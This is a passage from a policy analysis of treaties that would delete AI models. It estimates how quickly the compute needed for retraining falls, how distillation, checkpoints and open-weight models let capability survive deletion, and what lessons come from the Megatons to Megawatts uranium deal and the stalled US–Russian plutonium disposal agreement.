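The other big gain came in 2022, when DeepMind's Chinchilla work showed that developers had been building models too large for the amount of text they trained on. Correcting this also saves more compute as training runs grow. Extrapolated to training runs of 10²³ FLOP, all the changes together cut the compute needed by a factor of more than 20,000, with nearly all of the savings coming from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction. This averages about 2.2-fold a year.

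In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes considers a hypothetical in which everyone switches to Transformers in 2018 and nobody improves a method again. If the Transformer's advantage is ten times larger at the scale of 2025 than at the scale of 2018, Ho's procedure would still record a tenfold gain over those seven years, or about 40 percent a year, only because the runs got bigger. Byrnes thinks improvements to the learning algorithm itself, apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, have produced less than a tenfold gain since 2018.

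He also doubts a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that methods improve about fourfold a year, and suspects that some of that gain is double counted. Suppose a company uses 60 percent of its chips' capacity, buys more chips, drops to 40 percent because the larger cluster is harder to coordinate, and then gets back to 60. Its engineers may count the recovery as a 1.5-fold improvement in methods, while everyone else has already counted the new chips as more compute.

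This is a good argument against attributing the threefold figure to a steady stream of new ideas, but the measurements behind the argument have limits. Gundlach's experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the result at 10²³ is an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude, as Epoch AI points out. The experiments also cover methods only up to mid-2023, which leaves out reasoning training. One of Byrnes's commenters noted that Ho's data include models of similar compute from different years, which in principle makes it possible to separate the effect of time from that of scale. In practice, compute rose so steadily over time that the two effects are hard to separate.

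The dispute affects estimates of the compute needed to retrain a deleted model, though neither side discusses this. The original was presumably a Transformer with a sensible balance of size and data, so a state retraining it would gain nothing further from adopting either. Each year's replacement run would also be smaller than the last, and methods that work best at large scale help smaller runs less. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates the effect with made-up numbers in which mixture of experts might reduce compute by a factor of 4 at 10²⁵ FLOP but only 1.1 at 10²⁰. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, Ho's threefold figure overstates how fast the compute needed for retraining falls.

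But their argument does not refute Scher's comparisons. Both Qwen models are Transformers from after 2022, and the second still needed only one eleventh as much compute as the first. Better data probably explains much of that reduction. Ho now thinks most measured progress comes from data, including text that other models write. Byrnes agrees that better data lowers the compute needed to reach a given test score, though he does not know by how much. Byrnes's scepticism is mainly about loss, while Scher measures test scores, so they disagree less than a reader might infer from their headline numbers.

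### Choosing a rate

Ho's own best guess, counting all stages of training, is that the compute needed to match a given model falls tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval from twofold to 50-fold. He says he might give a different figure on another day. The table lists his estimate with the others and adds one by Whitfill and colleagues.

| Estimate | What it covers | Fall per year | Interval | Halving time |
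|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 (95%) | 7.6 months |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly pre-training | 3-fold | 2 to 40 (95%) | 7.6 months |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly pre-training | 6-fold | 2 to 50 (95%) | 4.6 months |
| Scher, median of thresholds | Models of 2023–2025 | 16-fold | – | 3 months |
| Scher, weighted average | Models of 2023–2025 | 57-fold | – | 2 months |
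| Scher, personal estimate | Last two years and the next | 20-fold | 2 to 200 (80%) | 2.8 months |
| Ho, personal estimate | All training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 (80%) | 3.6 months |

For the first year or two after a model appears, the most defensible estimate seems to be that the compute needed to match it falls about tenfold a year. Scher's median comes from the most relevant data, but it is probably inflated by selecting record-holding models and by developers tuning models to benchmarks. The threefold estimates leave out most of what developers have gained since 2023. A rate of three or four times a year is still quite possible, and someone arguing that deletion is durable could cite credible estimates for it.

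However, the compute needed to match a given model can't keep falling about tenfold a year for long. If it had done so for GPT-2 since 2019, one H100 could now match that model in about a tenth of a second. The actual run took three hours on eight H100s and used 100 times as many operations as even a threefold yearly fall would imply. Either the fall slows as a capability ages, or the last few years have been exceptionally fast. The difference matters greatly for a deletion meant to last a decade.

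The rates also depend on which other models still exist. Ho and colleagues tried to exclude models that had learned from the outputs of stronger ones. Scher included them, reasoning that developers will use any existing model that helps. That is a fair assumption today, but it may not hold after a treaty has removed the strongest models.

### Whether the pace is rising

All of these estimates use models from before 2026, and progress at the frontier appears to have sped up since. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as before. Epoch links the speed-up to the arrival of reasoning models and reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards its successes.

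The closest outside look at a single company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff had access to Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence is Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, which includes internal tests and unreleased models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

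Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other companies lowers the figure to 1.4. To explain the lower figure, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to public benchmarks than its rivals' are.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the speed-up. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative view that help from AI now accounts for about 80 percent of the speed-up.

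If so, methods must be improving much more than twice as fast as before, because they are only one of the inputs. If compute and methods used to contribute equally, and progress doubles while compute grows at its old pace, methods must contribute three times as much as before. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, puts the figure at perhaps 2.5 to 3 in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). These are speeds on a logarithmic scale, so tripling the pace turns a threefold yearly gain into a 27-fold one. Cotra also estimates that the researchers themselves must be working around ten times as fast, since they also need compute for experiments and each new idea is harder to find than the last. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about twelvefold.

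*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a long-running comment thread, offered a less dramatic explanation in November 2026. Progress in OpenAI's models sped up about twofold in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning training, and nobody credited AI assistants, which were not yet good enough to have caused it. Anthropic's models showed no similar speedup until late 2025, so Anthropic may be getting the same one-time jump a year later. This would explain why the frontier as a whole has not sped up twice.

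Anthropic's own account of its first big jump fits this reading. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* (2026), an analysis of the company's Claude Mythos Preview model, reports that the index had been rising by 15.5 points a year and then rose by 28.8. After interviewing the people involved, Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research, not AI help. METR also thinks that other factors influenced the speed-up in late 2025. The case for AI as the cause therefore depends on why progress has stayed fast during 2026, and Anthropic redacted METR's reasons on that point. AI plausibly does much of the work now, given what research agents achieved on small models this year, but outsiders can't check the 80 percent figure.

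A month later, Anthropic published Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, in which its chief science officer discloses how the pre-training loss of its models has changed over time and warns that loss misses whatever reinforcement learning adds. A Japanese news report, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), gives examples from the article that show how much is missed. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly the same loss, but they score 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 also have the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5. At the old pace of 15.5 points a year, the ten-point gap between Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet equals almost eight months of progress, and an estimate based on loss, such as Ho's from 2024, would miss nearly all of it.

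Anthropic also disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated the company's compute and that much of the recent gain came from better algorithms. He thinks progress may speed up further as AI does more of the research, even if training runs hardly grow.

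These disclosures make the older catch-up estimates less reliable. If a database overestimates a closed model's compute, every later model that matches it with less compute looks like a bigger advance than it was. Vladimir Nesov had put the Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but in a discussion on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) he roughly halved his estimate of the computing power behind them. He also guesses that the pre-training methods that became available during 2026 cut the compute needed about threefold, so a model that took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP before them would now take 10²⁶. His guess leaves out any gains in the later stages of training.

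It is also unclear how much faster progress at the leading developers would help a state that had left a treaty. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If the company is right, only one developer may know the method that needs the least compute to match last year's model, and a withdrawing state would have to employ that developer, steal its methods or rediscover them. Rediscovering them would be slower than it is today if most of the speedup comes from AI, because the treaty would have deleted the models that now help with the research.

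## Distilled and open-weight models: capability that survives the deletion

A state that leaves a deletion treaty may not have to train a new model from scratch. It could train an existing model on answers the deleted one gave while it was still running, resume training from a half-finished version, or download someone else's model that is nearly as good. Any of these would cost far less than a full training run.

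### Learning from a stronger model's answers

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The developer collects a large set of prompts in some area, such as programming problems, sends them to the teacher, and stores the answers, including the written-out reasoning if the teacher outputs it. The developer then discards the bad answers, for instance by running each program to see whether it works. The remaining prompts and answers form an ordinary training set. For each token of each answer, the training program adjusts the student's weights to make that token more probable.

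A developer that has the teacher's weights can store more than the answers. It can record the probability q(v) that the teacher gave to every possible next token v, and train the student's own probabilities p(v) to minimise

−Σ q(v) log p(v)

If the teacher model gave one word a probability of 60 percent and another 30 percent, a student trained on those probabilities learns that both were reasonable, whereas a stored answer contains only the word the teacher picked. Outsiders rarely see these probabilities, but a state could record them for billions of tokens in the weeks before it deletes its own model.

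Distillation is cheap because the teacher's developer has already paid for the hardest part. Models learn to reason largely through reinforcement learning, a process of trial and error in which most attempts are wasted. A student model trained on a teacher's answers learns from successful reasoning from the start. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese research details distillation for military use* calls distillation a shortcut to one of the most expensive abilities to develop.

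In its January 2025 report on the R1 model, the Chinese company DeepSeek compared two ways of training the same model, which had 32 billion weights. The model solved 72.6 percent of the problems from a hard mathematics contest for school students after training on about 800,000 examples, most of them produced with R1, and 47 percent after more than 10,000 steps of trial and error without R1's help.

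Researchers also train models on far smaller sets of answers. A Reuters review of Chinese papers and patents, carried in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), reports that researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them to make 10,750 examples in two languages, and used these to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. If an example averages 2,000 tokens, one pass through the set takes about 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, roughly an 800,000th of the compute Alibaba used to train the original model.

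That ratio makes distillation look better than it is, because the student had already learned nearly everything it knew from Alibaba's own training run. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, claims in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) that the technique moves abilities to smaller models with minimal loss of performance. Reuters says more cautiously that distillation can preserve selected skills but can't reproduce everything a leading model does or remove the need for advanced chips. Even that limited ability is worrying for a treaty, since the reason for deleting a model may be a single skill.

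### Snapshots and smaller relatives

Besides old answers, a developer might keep checkpoints, which are snapshots of the weights that the program saves every so often during a long training run so that a hardware failure doesn't ruin weeks of work. In the earlier example of a seventeen-day run, a state that kept a checkpoint from four-fifths of the way through would have about three and a half days of training left.

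Developers also make variants of a finished model. Some are compressed copies that store each weight less precisely and do almost everything the original does. Others are distilled models, which are smaller and trained on the original's outputs. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) mentions that leading companies routinely distil their own models to sell cheaper versions. A treaty that limited models by ability might allow a state to keep these smaller models, which it could later use to write training data for a replacement or to grade its attempts.

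### What the laboratories report

Outsiders also collect models' answers, on a scale that makes complete deletion hard to imagine. In January 2025 OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen signs of distillation, which it suspected came from DeepSeek. In February 2026 it complained to Congress about disguised copying by DeepSeek. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks* reports that Google counted more than 100,000 requests to Gemini in a single campaign.

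Anthropic gave the most detailed account the same month. It accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of holding over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of these. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. DeepSeek made only about 150,000 exchanges, but in some of them it had Claude grade other answers against a list of criteria. Such grades provide the reward signal for trial-and-error training.

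The accusations continued into the autumn, when OpenAI alleged wide-scale distillation by Moonshot (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). China's Ministry of Commerce had already rejected similar charges from US agencies as baseless and described distillation as a neutral, widely used technique (eSecurity Planet, *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*).

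These companies are accusing their competitors, and outsiders can't check the account records behind the accusations. People also disagree about how much the copying helped. One US official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms and data.

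For deletion, the dispute about the past matters less than the fact that the answers now exist outside the companies that made the models. If each of the 16 million exchanges with Claude came to 2,000 tokens, the whole archive would be 32 billion tokens, or about 130 gigabytes of plain text, which would fit on a memory stick. Training a model with 100 billion weights on it once would take about 1.9 × 10²² FLOP, or less than six days on 100 chips. Building such an archive doesn't require fraudulent accounts, either. Martindale (2026) points out in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that direct campaigns may be fairly simple to stop, but buying conversations that third parties have stored is much harder to detect.

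### How far behind the open models are

A withdrawing state might not need any of this if it can download a model as good as the one it deleted. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, calculated how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). He took the score of each major open-weight model and looked up when a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

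The gap for Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. It has grown by a day each day since because no better open model has appeared, so measuring the lag at release makes open models look closer than they usually are. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A treaty would presumably cover those models too, and the lag would be longer if measured from them.

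Other measurements of the gap range from three to ten months, depending mostly on the test. Using its Capabilities Index, Epoch AI put the average at four months for the first part of 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison across 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see.

In cybersecurity, the ability governments worry about most now, open models lag further behind closed ones than Raschka's overall figure suggests. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* placed GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind the best closed models. The UK's AI Security Institute had found a lag of four to seven months for two earlier open models. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares this with six to ten months through most of 2025.

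### Why nobody can recall a published model

An open-weight model is a file, and everyone who downloads it gets a complete copy that runs without an internet connection or the developer's permission. The developer can take down the download page or change the licence, but neither step affects the copies people already have, and nobody keeps a list of them. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less before. Inspectors searching for copies of such a model would have to check home computers too.

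The developer also loses control over how the model is used. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a test in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks in offensive hacking or in biology with possible military uses. Refusals would not stop a state that has the weights, because further training can remove them.

Withholding a single model can achieve little, as the case of Claude Mythos shows. In April 2026 Anthropic limited the preview version of Mythos to selected organisations because of the model's skill at hacking. By late September, Ruberry reports, Anthropic was warning that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 rivalled Mythos in that skill. Epoch AI then found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 per attack. If Anthropic had erased Mythos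 in April instead of restricting it, anyone could still have downloaded a rival that autumn. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, had drawn much the same conclusion in June, when the open models were somewhat weaker.

A treaty that deleted every closed model today but left the published ones alone would therefore set the leading states back by about three months in general ability, on Raschka's figures, and by perhaps twice that in hacking. A state that withdrew could continue training from Kimi K3.1 Pro instead of from random weights. It could also train a new model on an open model's outputs, and no company could cut off its access. Companies already do this. According to Sequoia Capital's *To Distill, or Not to Distill?*, the American laboratory Thinking Machines used data generated by an earlier Kimi model to train its own model, Inkling.

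### How widely to draw a deletion duty

US consumer protection law has a precedent for requiring a company to delete models as well as the data used to build them. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled with Everalbum, whose Ever app stored people's photos. The agency alleged that Everalbum had misled users about face recognition and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. The company had also combined millions of faces from users' pictures with public datasets to build technology for other businesses. The order required Everalbum to delete the departed users' photos, the numerical descriptions of faces it had made without consent, and any model or algorithm developed "in whole or in part" with the biometric data it had collected from users.

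The FTC used the same wording a year later against WW International, formerly Weight Watchers. Its Kurbo app had collected data from children as young as eight without their parents' permission. WW paid $1.5 million and had to destroy both the data and any algorithms built with them. A 2023 order against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid added a requirement to instruct outside companies to delete what they had received.

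These orders had to require deleting both the data and the models. Otherwise, Everalbum could have erased the photos and kept using the models trained on them, or erased the models and trained new ones from the photos. An AI treaty would face the same problem across more models, because one model's outputs can train a second, whose outputs can train a third.

| What survives | How it shortens the way back | Who is likely to hold it |
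|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints | Training resumes where the snapshot was taken | The developer |
| Compressed or fine-tuned copies | They do nearly all that the original did | The developer, business customers |
| Smaller distilled models | They write training data or serve as a starting point | The developer, or anyone if published |
| Stored answers, probabilities and synthetic datasets | A new student trains on them directly | The developer, customers, rivals, data sellers |
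| Models trained to grade answers | They supply rewards for trial-and-error training | The developer |
| Training data | The state saves the work of collecting and filtering it again | The developer, its suppliers |
| Open-weight models of similar ability | There is little left to rebuild | Anyone |

The FTC's wording would be hard to copy into a treaty, though. Everalbum was one company with one collection of photos, and it could confirm the deletion in a sworn statement. A popular AI model's answers are in the files of millions of customers and all over the web, where later developers collect them as training text, often without knowing it. A rule against anything trained "in whole or in part" on those answers would cover almost every language model made since. A rule limited to datasets built for training would be easier to enforce, but it would leave the raw conversations in place, and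 a developer could turn those into a dataset with a few days' work.

### Catching up without a teacher

If a treaty removed all the strongest models and most of their outputs, retraining might get cheaper more slowly than the measured rates imply. Researchers measured those rates in years when anyone trying to match the previous year's best model could learn from newer ones. Even the GPT-2 record depends partly on a newer model. To create FineWeb-Edu, the collection of web pages behind Karpathy's $73 run, its makers used Meta's Llama 3 to grade several hundred thousand pages for educational value and trained a filter on the grades, which nobody could have done in 2019 because no comparable model existed.

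DeepSeek's experiment is the clearest evidence that a teacher model matters, although it covers only one small model and one kind of problem. Hacking offers a larger test. Anthropic's filters block requests for advanced attacks, so rivals can collect few useful answers to them. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, this may be why Moonshot's Kimi K3 kept up with US models on standard benchmarks but fell well behind them on the AI Security Institute's exploit tests, where the US models had their safeguards switched off. Open models' longer lag in cybersecurity fits this explanation, but it could also be because Chinese companies have put less effort into hacking.

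Other evidence suggests that the slowdown would be moderate. GLM-5.3 rivaled Mythos within about half a year, although few people had access to Mythos and filters protected the related models that were public. Ho and colleagues (2025) got similar estimates whether or not they included distilled models, but they could not separate distilled models from others well because companies disclose so little about their training data.

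Nobody has measured how fast the compute needed for retraining would fall without stronger models to learn from. If learning from them accounts for half of recent progress on a logarithmic scale, a tenfold yearly fall would become roughly threefold, and the halving time would double to about seven months. Retraining without stronger models would still be very unlikely to take more compute than the original model did, because the original developer had no stronger model to learn from and the methods used in that first run would still be known.

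Models just below the treaty's threshold would remain legal, and a state could use them to filter data, write exercises and grade answers, much as frontier developers do now. Any slowdown would also last only until one state trained a replacement and let others use it, because everyone else could then train models on its answers.

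## Weapons uranium and plutonium: destroying a stock of enriched material

The closest nuclear counterpart to deleting a model is Russia's sale of its surplus weapons uranium. Between 1995 and 2013, Russia diluted 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium (HEU) from its weapons programme and sold the result to the United States as reactor fuel, while its enrichment plants kept running. A parallel plan to get rid of surplus plutonium in both countries went much worse.

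### The uranium purchase

Thomas Neff, a researcher at MIT, proposed the purchase in 1991. The United States and the Soviet Union had just agreed to cut about 5,000 warheads each, and many Western experts doubted that the collapsing Soviet state could keep its nuclear material safe. Russia badly needed dollars, but it insisted on diluting the uranium at home because the exact mix of isotopes was secret. The United States and Russia signed an agreement in February 1993.

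*Looking Back*, by Pavlov and Rybachenkov, former officials in Russia's atomic energy and foreign ministries, describes how the dilution worked. Natural uranium is about 0.7 percent U-235, reactor fuel 4 to 5 percent and weapons uranium about 90 percent. Russian plants turned the weapons uranium into a gas and mixed it with a much larger stream of uranium gas at 1.5 percent U-235. They made the larger stream from depleted uranium, which is left over from earlier enrichment, to limit the amount of U-234, an isotope that spoils reactor fuel. By 2000 they were diluting 30 tonnes of weapons uranium a year into 900 tonnes of fuel. American monitors measured the flow and enrichment in the two pipes going in and the one coming out, at first in person and later with remote instruments.

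The last cylinders of uranium fuel reached Baltimore in December 2013. World Nuclear News' *Megatons to Megawatts program concludes* (2013) reports that the program delivered more than 14,000 tonnes of fuel, which supplied nearly a tenth of American electricity for fifteen years.

The deal nearly ended early, in 1999, when nationalists in the Duma, Russia's lower house, called for withdrawal. Critics claimed that Russia was getting about a tenth of what the uranium was worth and was weakening its own defences. Rybachenkov, who spoke at the hearing for the foreign ministry, answered that by Western estimates Russia would still have another 700 tonnes of HEU, and that the nuclear industry needed the money. The Duma rejected the proposal. Pavlov and Rybachenkov estimate that Russia earned up to $17 billion from the deal, and that in 1999 this income made up almost 3 percent of federal revenue.

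Russia could sell the enrichment work in its warheads to power companies. A state that deletes a model has nothing comparable to sell, because erasing the weights doesn't recover the computation used to train them. Any compensation would have to come from the other parties to the treaty.

### How much work the uranium held

An enrichment plant splits a stream of uranium in two. One part comes out richer in U-235 and the other, which engineers call tails, comes out poorer. Suppose a plant makes 1 kilogram of 90 percent uranium and leaves 0.3 percent of U-235 in the tails. Because the U-235 going in must equal the U-235 coming out, the plant needs

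F = (0.90 − 0.003) / (0.00711 − 0.003) ≈ 218.2 kg

of natural uranium, and 217.2 kilograms leave as tails.

Engineers measure the effort of this separation in separative work units (SWU). EIA's *Uranium Marketing Annual Report* (2026), from the US government's energy statistics agency, gives the standard formula. It assigns a value to each kilogram of uranium according to x, the share of U-235 in it:

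V(x) = (1 − 2x) ln((1 − x)/x)

The value is zero for an even mixture of U-235 and the heavier isotopes, and rises as the uranium approaches purity in either direction. The separative work is the value of everything that comes out minus the value of what went in. V is 1.758 for the 90 percent product, 5.771 for the tails and 4.869 for natural uranium, so

SWU = 1.758 + 217.2 × 5.771 − 218.2 × 4.869 ≈ 193

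Producing one kilogram of weapons uranium takes about 193 separative work units (SWU), so Russia's 500 tonnes took about 96 million. At the average price American reactor operators paid in 2025, $108.70 per SWU, that work would be worth about $10.5 billion. The operators bought 13 million SWU that year, so replacing the whole stock would take more than seven years' worth of their purchases.

Russia sold the enrichment work for somewhat less. When Energy Daily reported on the deal, USEC, the American company that bought the fuel, had paid more than $6.7 billion for the enrichment component and expected the total to exceed $8 billion. Russia charged for 5.5 million SWU in a year when it diluted 30 tonnes. At that rate, all 500 tonnes would come to about 92 million SWU, and $8 billion would work out to an average of around $87 per SWU.

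Pavlov and Rybachenkov estimate that 500 tonnes of weapons uranium was enough for 20,000 warheads, or 25 kilograms each. Enriching the uranium for one warhead takes about 4,800 separative work units (SWU), for which a power company would pay roughly half a million dollars. That price is a reasonable guide to the cost of replacing the material for a state like Russia, which kept four large enrichment plants running. It means little for a state without its own plant, because no commercial supplier would knowingly enrich uranium for a bomb.

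### Dilution and burning

Dilution spreads the U-235 through a larger mass of uranium but destroys none of it. Mixing 30 tonnes at 90 percent with 870 tonnes at 1.5 percent gives 900 tonnes of fuel at about 4.45 percent. Enriching this fuel back to 90 percent takes only about 60 SWU per kilogram of product if the tails are again 0.3 percent. Just undoing the mixing, with tails at 1.5 percent, would take about 36 SWU per kilogram.

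Enriching uranium to reactor grade takes more than two thirds of the work needed to reach weapons grade. To make 1 kilogram of weapons uranium, a plant first reduces about 218 kilograms of natural uranium to 22 kilograms of reactor fuel, then reduces those 22 kilograms to one.

*Defining Disarmament*, an essay from the Washington research institute CSIS, therefore exaggerates when it describes diluted uranium as no more of a threat than the uranium in the Earth's crust. That would be true only if someone diluted it to the natural level of enrichment, and a power company would have no reason to buy the result.

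Shipping the fuel to the United States put it out of Russia's reach, and American reactors then burned it. In *Understanding the Principle of Irreversibility*, Mayhew and Sokov treat the disposal as irreversible only once the fuel had been burned. Inside a reactor, most of the U-235 atoms split into lighter elements. Spent fuel typically contains less than 1 percent U-235, about as much as natural uranium, and also contains intensely radioactive waste, so a state that wanted weapons uranium would do better to start from ore.

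Burning the fuel also leaves some plutonium in the spent fuel, since a reactor turns part of the U-238 into plutonium. But American reactors would have made similar amounts from any other fuel, so the purchase didn't add much to the world's plutonium.

Burning HEU destroyed those particular atoms permanently, but Russia can still produce more by enriching new uranium at the full 193 SWU per kilogram. Replacing a deleted model likewise means paying for a full training run. Anything short of burning the uranium or completely deleting the model leaves the state with less work to do to replace it.

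| What the state still has | Work to make 1 kg of weapons uranium | Work for 25 kg | Closest counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons uranium in a store | None | None | Weights in a sealed vault |
| Reactor fuel at 4.45 percent | 60 SWU | 1,500 SWU | A checkpoint or a distilled model |
| Natural uranium and a plant | 193 SWU | 4,800 SWU | Data, chips and training code |

### Plutonium

Weapons plutonium is harder to get rid of. The CSIS essay explains that diluting uranium works because U-238 is plentiful, useless as the core of a bomb and chemically identical to U-235. Plutonium can't be diluted this way, because reactors produce it as a mixture of isotopes that a bomb-maker can use directly, and the isotopes that would spoil it exist only in tiny amounts. Mixing plutonium with another element doesn't help much, because ordinary chemistry can separate the two without an enrichment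 plant.

The US National Academy of Sciences concluded in 1994 that destroying plutonium completely would cost too much. According to VCDNP, the Academy recommended the more modest goal of making weapons plutonium about as hard to get at as the plutonium in ordinary spent fuel from power stations. A state could do this by using the plutonium in reactor fuel or by mixing it with highly radioactive waste.

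Russia and the United States based their 2000 Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement on these methods, and each agreed to dispose of 34 tonnes. *Russia Suspends Plutonium Agreement* (Reif, 2016) estimates that the combined 68 tonnes is enough for about 17,000 weapons, or 4 kilograms each. Under a 2010 amendment, Russia was to burn its share in fast-neutron reactors, which suited its plans for civilian power. The United States was to make its share into mixed-oxide fuel, a blend of plutonium and uranium oxides, at a new plant in South Carolina. Both countries were to start in 2018.

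The American plant ran far over budget and behind schedule. In 2016 the Obama administration announced that it wanted to abandon the plant, mix the plutonium with an inert material and bury it. The agreement allowed a change of method only if both sides consented, and formal talks had not begun. On 3 October 2016 President Putin suspended Russia's participation, citing "unfriendly actions" by the United States and its inability to meet its obligations under the agreement. His conditions for resuming it included an end to all sanctions over Ukraine, compensation for the damage they had done, and fewer American troops in the newer NATO states. None of these conditions concerned plutonium. However, *Russia withdraws from the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement* (2025), from IPFM, a group of independent experts on nuclear material, traces the suspension largely to the dispute over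 the United States' unilateral decision to change the disposal method.

On 27 October 2025 Putin signed a law that formally ended Russia's participation in the agreement. According to IPFM, the agreement had never been in force, because Russia ratified it in 2011 but never officially published the ratification law. The 2016 decree also barred any military use of the 34 tonnes. Since the new law doesn't revoke the decree, IPFM concludes that the ban still seems to apply, although its legal status is unclear.

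The United States has changed course as well. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a halt to diluting and burying surplus plutonium, except where the government is obligated to South Carolina to continue. A year later the Department of Energy (2026) was negotiating with five companies that might turn nearly 20 tonnes of the material into fuel for advanced reactors. *Trump plan to give start-ups plutonium harvested from Cold War–era nuclear weapons* (Kovac, 2026) reports that experts consider the plan risky. If the companies succeed, the material will be less accessible than buried plutonium. Until then, plutonium the government had planned to bury will move between private plants.

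### Whether burial is irreversible

Russia objected on technical grounds that buried plutonium would keep its weapons-grade composition, whereas time in a reactor changes the mix of isotopes and makes it less convenient for weapons. Russia also objected that someone could dig the plutonium up again. The Department of Energy replied that finding, extracting and purifying the diluted plutonium would take prohibitive effort and money. The CSIS essay agrees with Russia about the risk of recovery, arguing that a state could mine its own repository within weeks, perhaps in secret, and that this might be quicker and cheaper than making new plutonium in a reactor.

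How well burial works depends on whom it is meant to stop. A thief would have to get past the guards and then mine hundreds of metres underground, so the Department of Energy is surely right about theft. But the government that owns the repository has the maps, the shafts and as much time as it wants. An agreement between two states is meant to restrain governments, so Russia had the stronger technical argument. Still, recovering the buried plutonium would have made little difference to either arsenal, because both countries hold so much other weapons plutonium.

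Reactors don't fully destroy plutonium either. They consume only part of the plutonium in mixed-oxide fuel, while the uranium in the same fuel breeds more. Radiation from the surrounding waste protects the remaining plutonium, but only about a tenth of that protection is left after a century, because the isotopes that emit most of the penetrating radiation after the first few years have half-lives of about thirty years. With uranium-free fuel, an advanced reactor could consume about 80 percent of the plutonium in one pass, and the operator could recycle the rest. But nobody has developed such a fuel on the necessary scale, and the programme would require a large fleet of reactors. The CSIS essay points out that a state could load those same reactors with uranium and produce new plutonium within months.

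Since the 1960s, inspectors have faced the question of when nuclear material can no longer be recovered. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) stops monitoring material once it is "practically irrecoverable", but the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP) found that the agency never formally defined the term. During the early negotiations, member states argued that the test should be economic as well as technical, because some recovery methods would work but cost too much. Later attempts to define when recovery becomes uneconomic failed, partly because waste comes in so many forms.

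The result of an economic test also depends on when it is applied. Better mining methods would make buried plutonium easier to recover, and spent fuel becomes easier to handle as its radiation fades, just as better training methods make a deleted model cheaper to replace. But the radiation that serves as the main protection around spent fuel takes three decades to halve, while the compute needed to match a recent model probably halves in less than a year.

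### What was scarce about the uranium

Uranium is a common metal, so it is misleading to describe destroying HEU as taking away a scarce ingredient, as people often do with nuclear material. Buyers pay separately for natural uranium and for the work of enriching it, and the contract between Russia and the United States set a price for each. In 1996 Congress put strict quotas on selling the natural uranium that came with the deal. The quotas left so little room for it on the American market that USEC could no longer pay for it, and deliveries later stopped for more than six months.

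The two governments settled the matter in March 1999. From then on, the United States paid Russia only for the enrichment and returned an equivalent amount of natural uranium, as EIA's *Megatons to Megawatts program will conclude at the end of 2013* (2013) describes. Russia permanently gave up only the enrichment work.

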